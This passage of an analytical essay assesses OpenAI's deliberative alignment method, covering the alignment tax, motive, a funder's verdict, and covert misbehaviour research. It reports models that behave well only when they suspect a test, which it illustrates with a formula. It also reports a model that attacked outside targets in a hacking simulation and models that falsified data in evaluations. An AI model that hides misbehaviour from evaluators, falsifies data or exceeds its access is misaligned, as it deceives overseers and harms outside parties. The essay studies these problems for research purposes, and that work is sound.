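The method could also make a model less capable, and this loss, called an alignment tax, can be large for reasoning models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 15 points of reasoning accuracy after learning to refuse directly. Safety data that included reasoning reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

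*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the tax arises because developers usually take safety examples from a different model or from people, and this unfamiliar text disrupts the model's own way of reasoning. Rewriting the examples in the model's own style preserved much more of its accuracy, and the loss was larger when the examples differed more from that style. In OpenAI's method the model writes its own examples, so the tax on o1 may have been small. The announcement doesn't give o1's reasoning scores before and after safety training, so the figure is unknown.

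### Who else would have done it, and why OpenAI did

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". Anthropic had published Constitutional AI two years earlier, and the missing part was a model that could reason well enough to use the rules. Once several companies had such models, one of them would probably have tried the combination.

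There is some direct evidence of parallel work. The first version of *Don't Command, Cultivate* came out on November 28, 2024, about three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and its experiments included training open models to analyse requests carefully before answering. But the researchers also studied o1, whose preview was already public, so their work wasn't independent of OpenAI's. A reasonable guess is that another developer would have had a similar method within a year of o1, though this could easily be off by many months.

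The motive is equally hard to determine. Guan and colleagues argue that as models improve, fewer people will be qualified to label their answers, so safety training has to rely less on human labels. That is a real safety problem, and solving it also saves money. Following a content policy likewise protects both the public and the company's reputation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, one of OpenAI's founders was proud of the work because it "may apply to AGI and beyond". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The founder's praise came after the work had succeeded, so it is among the weakest grades of evidence about motive.

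Guan and colleagues find it encouraging that o1's reasoning made safety training more effective, but they warn that this trend may not last, because more capable models could develop goals of their own or seek power. Like Anthropic's warnings about Constitutional AI, this warning makes a safety motive more believable. Still, nothing published about the method shows that OpenAI gave up performance or revenue for it.

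### Covert misbehaviour

Mowshowitz mainly objected that refusing forbidden requests is a narrow kind of safety. He thought the method would help an AI with good aims avoid mistakes within a set of written rules, but would only make an AI with bad aims better at pursuing them. He also worried that a training loop in which models judge models could reinforce an early error. One of his readers asked what a model should do when every available action might break a rule.

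In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used deliberative alignment to try to reduce covert misbehaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people responsible for it. Such misbehaviour is much closer to the danger that worries Mowshowitz, but it is also much harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

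If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of cases, then

*measured misbehaviour* = *a* × *rate when suspicious* + (1 − *a*) × *rate when not suspicious*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of cases when it suspects a test and 12 percent when it doesn't. If it is suspicious 10 percent of the time, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 11 percent. If training raises suspicion to 60 percent of the time and changes nothing else, they will measure 6 percent. Misbehaviour seems to have fallen by almost half, but the rate is still 12 percent with real users who give the model no reason for suspicion.

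Researchers disagree about how much this happens. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which misbehaviour rose after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. The same paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model being tested seemed to recognise the evaluation.

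*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a high-stakes task may make a model suspicious whether or not it is being tested. If the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, the test still predicts its behaviour.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI still teaches its models written rules, but as part of a larger programme. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra learned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, by working through many varied examples. OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. In June 2026 it described another method, which mixes a small amount of training on beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning.

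Researchers in an Anthropic programme taught the rules differently in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Before any alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the rules. Models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents.

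The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Explicit rules therefore look promising, since Astra followed a written limit far more reliably than one it had to infer. But Astra often considered that the whole situation might be simulated, which is a problem with such tests.

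In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a 53 percent reduction. Excluding cases where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was 57 percent, so stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. Unstated suspicion could still explain part of it, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. None of these results isolates the effect of teaching Astra the rules.

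### The record

| Entry | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim and experiment | o1 gives fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and refuses no more harmless text requests, according to OpenAI's 2024 tests | High for those tests, low for newer attacks |
| Extension to covert misbehaviour | OpenAI and Apollo Research applied the method in 2025. Its effect on a model that doesn't suspect a test is unknown | Low |
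| Does the metric track capability? | Not factual knowledge, judging by o1-mini. Unknown for reasoning ability | Low |
| Matched-capability comparison | Unknown for o1. In small open models, plain refusals resist attacks at least about as well but block more harmless requests | Moderate for small models |
| Missing ablation | The same reasoning model with the same safety prompts, but without the text of the rules | High that it would be informative |
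| Capabilities externality | Probably close to none, if reasoning training doesn't count as part of the method | Moderate |
| Counterfactual baseline | A similar method from another developer, perhaps within a year | Low |
| Cost paid | Less human labelling. Any loss of reasoning ability in o1 is unknown | Moderate on labelling |
| Motive evidence | Safety and commercial reasons point the same way, with a candid warning but no known sacrifice | Moderate |

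### Verdict for a funder

A funder shouldn't pay to develop deliberative alignment further as a way to make models refuse harmful requests. Companies want models that refuse the right things and help with everything else, they can generate the training data cheaply, and OpenAI has already built a successor. A small grant would be better spent on the missing ablation, since a university group could run it on an open reasoning model, or on research into covert misbehaviour that controls for whether models recognise that they're being tested.

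A different entry for the counterfactual baseline would reverse this verdict. If developers of open-weight models were not using the method and had no plans to, a grant to adapt it for those models could provide protection that nobody else would fund.

### Verdict for an outside observer

OpenAI's claim that deliberative alignment made o1 safer is partly justified. The improvement on harmful requests was large, it didn't come from refusing more harmless text requests, and teaching a model the rules is a plausible cause. But these results concern compliance with a content policy, and shouldn't be taken as evidence about whether o1 or its successors would deceive the people overseeing them.

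The matched-capability comparison could reverse this conclusion. If conventional safety training got the same reasoning model to 92 percent on the difficult requests with no more refusals of harmless ones, then teaching it the text of the rules would have added nothing that OpenAI's tests could detect.
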